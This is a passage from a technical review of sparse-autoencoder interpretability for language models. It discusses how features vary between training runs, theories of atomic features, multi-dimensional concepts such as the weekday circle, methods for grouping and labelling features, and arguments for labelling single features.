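A feature that reflects something in the model should reappear when the dictionary is trained again. EleutherAI trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting values. It matched the features of each pair one-to-one to maximize their overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its match was above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. In dictionaries with about 32,000 features, only 53% were shared. After a third training run, 35% of the features in the first dictionary still had no counterpart in either of the other two.

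Features that fired often were more likely to recur across training runs, and wider dictionaries overlapped less. The worst labels tended to belong to features without a counterpart in another run, but many of these features had good detection scores. A good score is therefore not evidence that another run would have produced a feature that fits the label.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap when they compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data. Label scores did not improve consistently with more data, and in several settings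 they got worse.

Unstable features may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that these features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur between runs. Two runs may therefore produce different directions within the same subspace, so a label that fits a direction from one run may match nothing in the other. If this is the main cause of instability, a label for the whole subspace would be more stable than labels for the directions inside it.

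Stable directions alone would not be enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that for some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders can activate different features on the same input, which is the problem of non-unique codes again. The paper also compares training runs. In two TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 active features corresponded, so the two lists of labels for the same token would differ in almost half their entries.

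The number rose to about 31 when the team allowed negative activations, which let one feature replace two with opposite directions. Each feature would then need a label for both signs. Adding a penalty that keeps the directions of active features close to perpendicular lowered the number to about 28, and an encoder that works in several steps lowered it to 22. The same encoder had made the active features agree almost perfectly on the simplest artificial data, but that success did not carry over to a real model.

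*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder. For each activation vector, its method searches for the sparse code that best rebuilds the vector from the current dictionary, then adjusts the dictionary. This takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder. Across four vision and language settings, directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs, and activations 35.9% more consistent, than the average of six kinds of sparse autoencoder. In tests on artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also recovered more of the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the directions are correct. Principal components, the directions along which data vary most, are the same every time they are computed from the same data, and few people would expect each of them to be a concept.

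### Two proposals for atomic features

In October 2026, two groups proposed definitions of an atomic feature and tests for it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, treat atomicity as a fact about the model. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed list of *M*, and that the directions are distinct enough for the active ones to be worked out from the sum. They prove that, if the inputs combine these features in sufficiently varied ways, no dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than *K* features at a time, and a dictionary with fewer than *M* features must sometimes use at least 2*K*.

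They illustrate this informally with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, this person would need another word that removes the sidewalk, so the new vocabulary would be no shorter than "tree" and "sidewalk".

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atomic feature. Under some conditions on the data and the number of active features, the theory implies that such a dictionary still learns the most common ones, and that wider dictionaries keep these while adding rarer ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested three predictions that follow, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector:

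- Common features should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every one of the five larger sizes, where a match means a cosine of at least 0.7.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components.
- General features that disappear through splitting should return when the dictionary is wide enough. For three known hierarchies (letter prefixes, places and species), features matched the categories best at the two largest sizes, at every level of the hierarchy.

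In one case, the feature for the prefix "a" got worse at medium widths and recovered at larger ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that an L0 that was too low had caused the dip.

Leask and colleagues found that wide dictionaries contain combinations of the features in narrow ones. The results of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg seem to conflict with this. For example, a single feature in one of their smaller dictionaries responds to data transformation, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and its direction splits into separate features of their largest dictionary. Splitting features this way can't establish which level is atomic, because it makes "Einstein" a sum of broad features in the first study and "transform" a sum of narrow features in the second.

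Part of the difference may come from sparsity. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues had about 35 to 44 active features (L0) at every width, whereas Peng, Kleinberg and Garg raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. EleutherAI's finding that wide dictionaries overlap less is easier to reconcile, because a wide dictionary can keep the common features and add many rare ones that don't recur. The larger uncertainty is whether the theory fits language models that process one token at a time, since both models tested were embedding models.

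The theory also guarantees less when one concept implies another. Let the parent concept have activation *z* and direction *a*, and let the child have activation *y* and direction *b*. Then for any λ of zero or more,

za + yb = (z + λy)a + y(b − λa)

Both dictionaries have the same two features active on the same inputs, but in the one on the right, the child's direction contains a negative amount of the parent's. A label that describes when the child fires would therefore be equally correct for either dictionary, but a label based on its direction would not be.

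*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines atomic units by what people need from an explanation. Features and concepts should match one to one, with no unused features and only a few active at a time. But someone must first choose the concepts and their level of detail. "Einstein" is atomic if the list of concepts includes individual scientists, but a combination if the list has nothing more specific than "scientist", "German" and "famous".

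Zhang and Wang call a feature dominant if it supplies a large share of the total activation on a typical input. Across hundreds of dictionaries, the ten most frequently firing features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation, and over 30% in some. The most dominant features had worse labels and more near-duplicates than the rest. An average that counts every feature equally therefore overstates how well the labels explain a typical activation.

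### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Even a perfectly stable dictionary would be a poor match for a concept that isn't a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define what it means for a concept to need several dimensions. Here a "multi-dimensional feature" is a part of the model's own representation, not a unit of a dictionary. Such a feature gives a point in a space of two or more dimensions for every input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space separates its coordinates into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of these conditions:

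- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The points form a mixture of separate groups, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog could be an example if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift satisfies either condition. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle. In an idealized version, with a radius of 1, the coordinates are:

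| Day | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The coordinates depend on each other. If the horizontal one is 0.62, the vertical one must be 0.78 or −0.78, and rotating the axes doesn't remove the dependence.

The second condition is less obvious, because the days do exclude one another. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the "Monday" coordinate would be zero on the other six days, and the points would easily separate into simpler parts. On the circle, no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points. Read literally, the condition would make the circle a mixture just because two of its points lie on a line, so Engels and colleagues measure the degree to which a feature is a mixture,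 as the largest share of points in a narrow band around any line. They also measure how much information the two coordinates share, at the rotation where they share least. An irreducible feature scores low on the first measure and high on the second.

They found the circles with ordinary sparse autoencoders. They grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt each activation from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the resulting points. The groups for days, months and years in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two measures.

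As with the months, sparsity favours several features around the circle over two that would often have to fire together. The labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" can then be correct for their features, but neither shows that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

Some models use this order. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29. Engels and colleagues moved the model's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day. When they varied the distance from the centre, the answer still depended mainly on the angle. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" also lay closer to Tuesday. A label of "day of the week" together with a position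 on the circle would fit this evidence.

It isn't clear how many concepts are like this. Engels and colleagues found few other clear examples, and they couldn't tell whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them. Their definition also concerns only how the points are distributed, not whether the model uses the feature. For example, GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

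### Labelling groups of features

One response is to label groups of features, starting with the clusters that Clarke and colleagues found. A label for the "of" cluster could name the scale of amounts, and the individual activations would give the position on it. But a label as broad as "amounts" is of little use without the positions, and the clusters depend on the chosen measure and cutoff. Grouping by co-activation can also miss the most natural groups. Features for different days of the week seldom fire together, so co-activation can link them only through another feature that fires with each of them. Grouping by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can link them directly.

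People also group features by hand into "supernodes" when they study attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. Deng and colleagues point out that such a graph can have hundreds of densely connected nodes and is hard to interpret until someone groups them. For a question about China's capital, a researcher might combine features for Chinese cities, Chinese politics and the word "China" into one supernode labelled "China". This makes the graph readable, and the researcher can choose groups that suit the question. But another researcher might choose different groups, the label hides any differences between the members, and a grouping made for one prompt may not suit the next.

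Deng and colleagues try to automate and test this grouping with semantic modules, which are groups of features that rise and fall together over a prompt. They remove a module to see what it does. Before any change, Gemma 2 2B gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% as the capital of China. When they removed the China module, the model's leading answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are still capitals, but not China's. When they removed the module for capitals instead, "China" became one of the leading answers.

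The team also removed one module and strengthened another, to see whether the model would answer a different question. Replacing China with Nigeria, for instance, should change "Beijing" to "Abuja", and replacing "capital" with "language" should change it to "Chinese". These are the average success rates:

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of a country | 96% | 93% | 90% |
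| Translation of a word | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing a verb, such as to its past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are strong evidence that modules combine predictably, since changing both modules worked almost as often as changing one. A reader could label each module, for example as "China" or "capital city", by what happens when it is removed. Deng and colleagues had a practical reason to do this, because the features' existing labels were unreliable. Some modules for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as about Scotland, and some modules for translation languages included features labelled as about programming. Deng and colleagues also report that modules captured concepts and relations more fully than single features did.

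Verbs were much harder. Attempts to change the relation to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never succeeded, although changing it to "first letter" worked 81% of the time. For translation and verbs, single modules were not enough, so the team combined several that seemed relevant. The method also starts from prompts about a concept the researcher already has in mind, so it can group the features for China but doesn't list everything else the model might represent.

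Tree-structured dictionaries keep single features but place each label under a more general one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from the activations of their widest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Labels can be short because the parent supplies the context, and when the feature for a general concept is inactive, a reader can look for the concept among its children. But a tree represents only containment, so it can't represent how Monday relates to Tuesday, and it has no single right place for "blue square", which belongs equally under "blue" and "square".

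### Describing the whole activation

Researchers can also train a language model to describe a complete activation vector without first breaking it into dictionary features. This extends the verbalizers that label a single direction. Given the vector for "ferry", for example, the verbalizer would write that the text is about taking a boat to work.

A description of the whole vector doesn't rely on independent additivity, because the verbalizer receives all the information together. If the vector distinguishes a red triangle beside a blue square from a blue triangle beside a red square, the description can too. It can also mention the order of the weekdays or how a feature's meaning changes in context. The description doesn't depend on which features a dictionary learned in a particular training run.

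The main drawback of describing whole vectors instead of labelling features is that there is no fixed unit to check. A feature's label predicts where that feature will fire on thousands of other texts, whereas a description of one vector applies only to that vector. The verbalizer may also fill gaps with plausible guesses, as when it turned the directions for love and coffee into "love of coffee". Testing for this would require changing the vector in a known way and checking whether the description changes to match. A description also doesn't provide a direction for steering, and comparing a million paragraph-long descriptions is harder than counting how often a feature fires.

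### The case for labelling single features

Defenders of single-feature labels can reply that much of the dependence comes from the limits of current dictionaries. Clarke and colleagues found smaller clusters in wider dictionaries, though part of that decline may come from their measure. The recovery of general features at large widths suggests that splitting comes at least partly from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. If so, the remedy is to train better dictionaries and keep the simple labels. But absorption has so far tended to increase with width, so extra features help only if training also allows enough of them to be active or protects the general ones.

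Another defence is that the usefulness of imperfect labels depends on the task. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues discuss disappointing results from two large evaluations, both of which tested known concepts. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and the other tested detection and steering on 500 concepts. For such tasks, a classifier can use the activations directly, which contain more information than the dictionary's reconstruction of them, and a user can prompt the model to mention a subject.

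These alternatives are less help to someone who doesn't know which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues' examples include predicting clicks on headlines, finding which topics separate the speeches of two parties in Congress, and finding what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem. They also propose searching for unknown sources of bias in a model's output and for spurious correlations in models that predict health outcomes. A dictionary supplies thousands of candidates, and their labels let a researcher read through the promising ones. Labels from the Congressional speeches include criticism of inaction by Congress, high-ranking military officers, and people called Katie or Kathryn.

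For this purpose, a label only has to suggest a hypothesis worth testing. Suppose a feature labelled "surprise" predicts clicks on headlines. A researcher can have people or a language model mark which headlines express surprise, and then test whether those headlines get more clicks. If they do, the finding no longer depends on the feature, and it doesn't matter whether the feature was atomic, would recur in another training run or missed some surprising headlines. If the label was wrong, the test will probably find no effect, and the researcher will have lost some time.

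This defence is strongest for questions about texts, since a person can check a text for surprise without a dictionary. It is weaker for questions about the model itself, because nobody can tell from an activation vector whether it contains a plan for the next rhyme. The check has to be an intervention, and intervening on a single feature brings back the problems of blended directions and side effects. A search that relies on labels can also miss a concept without any sign of failure. Testing can expose a false hint, but a concept that is split between several features or absorbed into others may never produce a hint to test.
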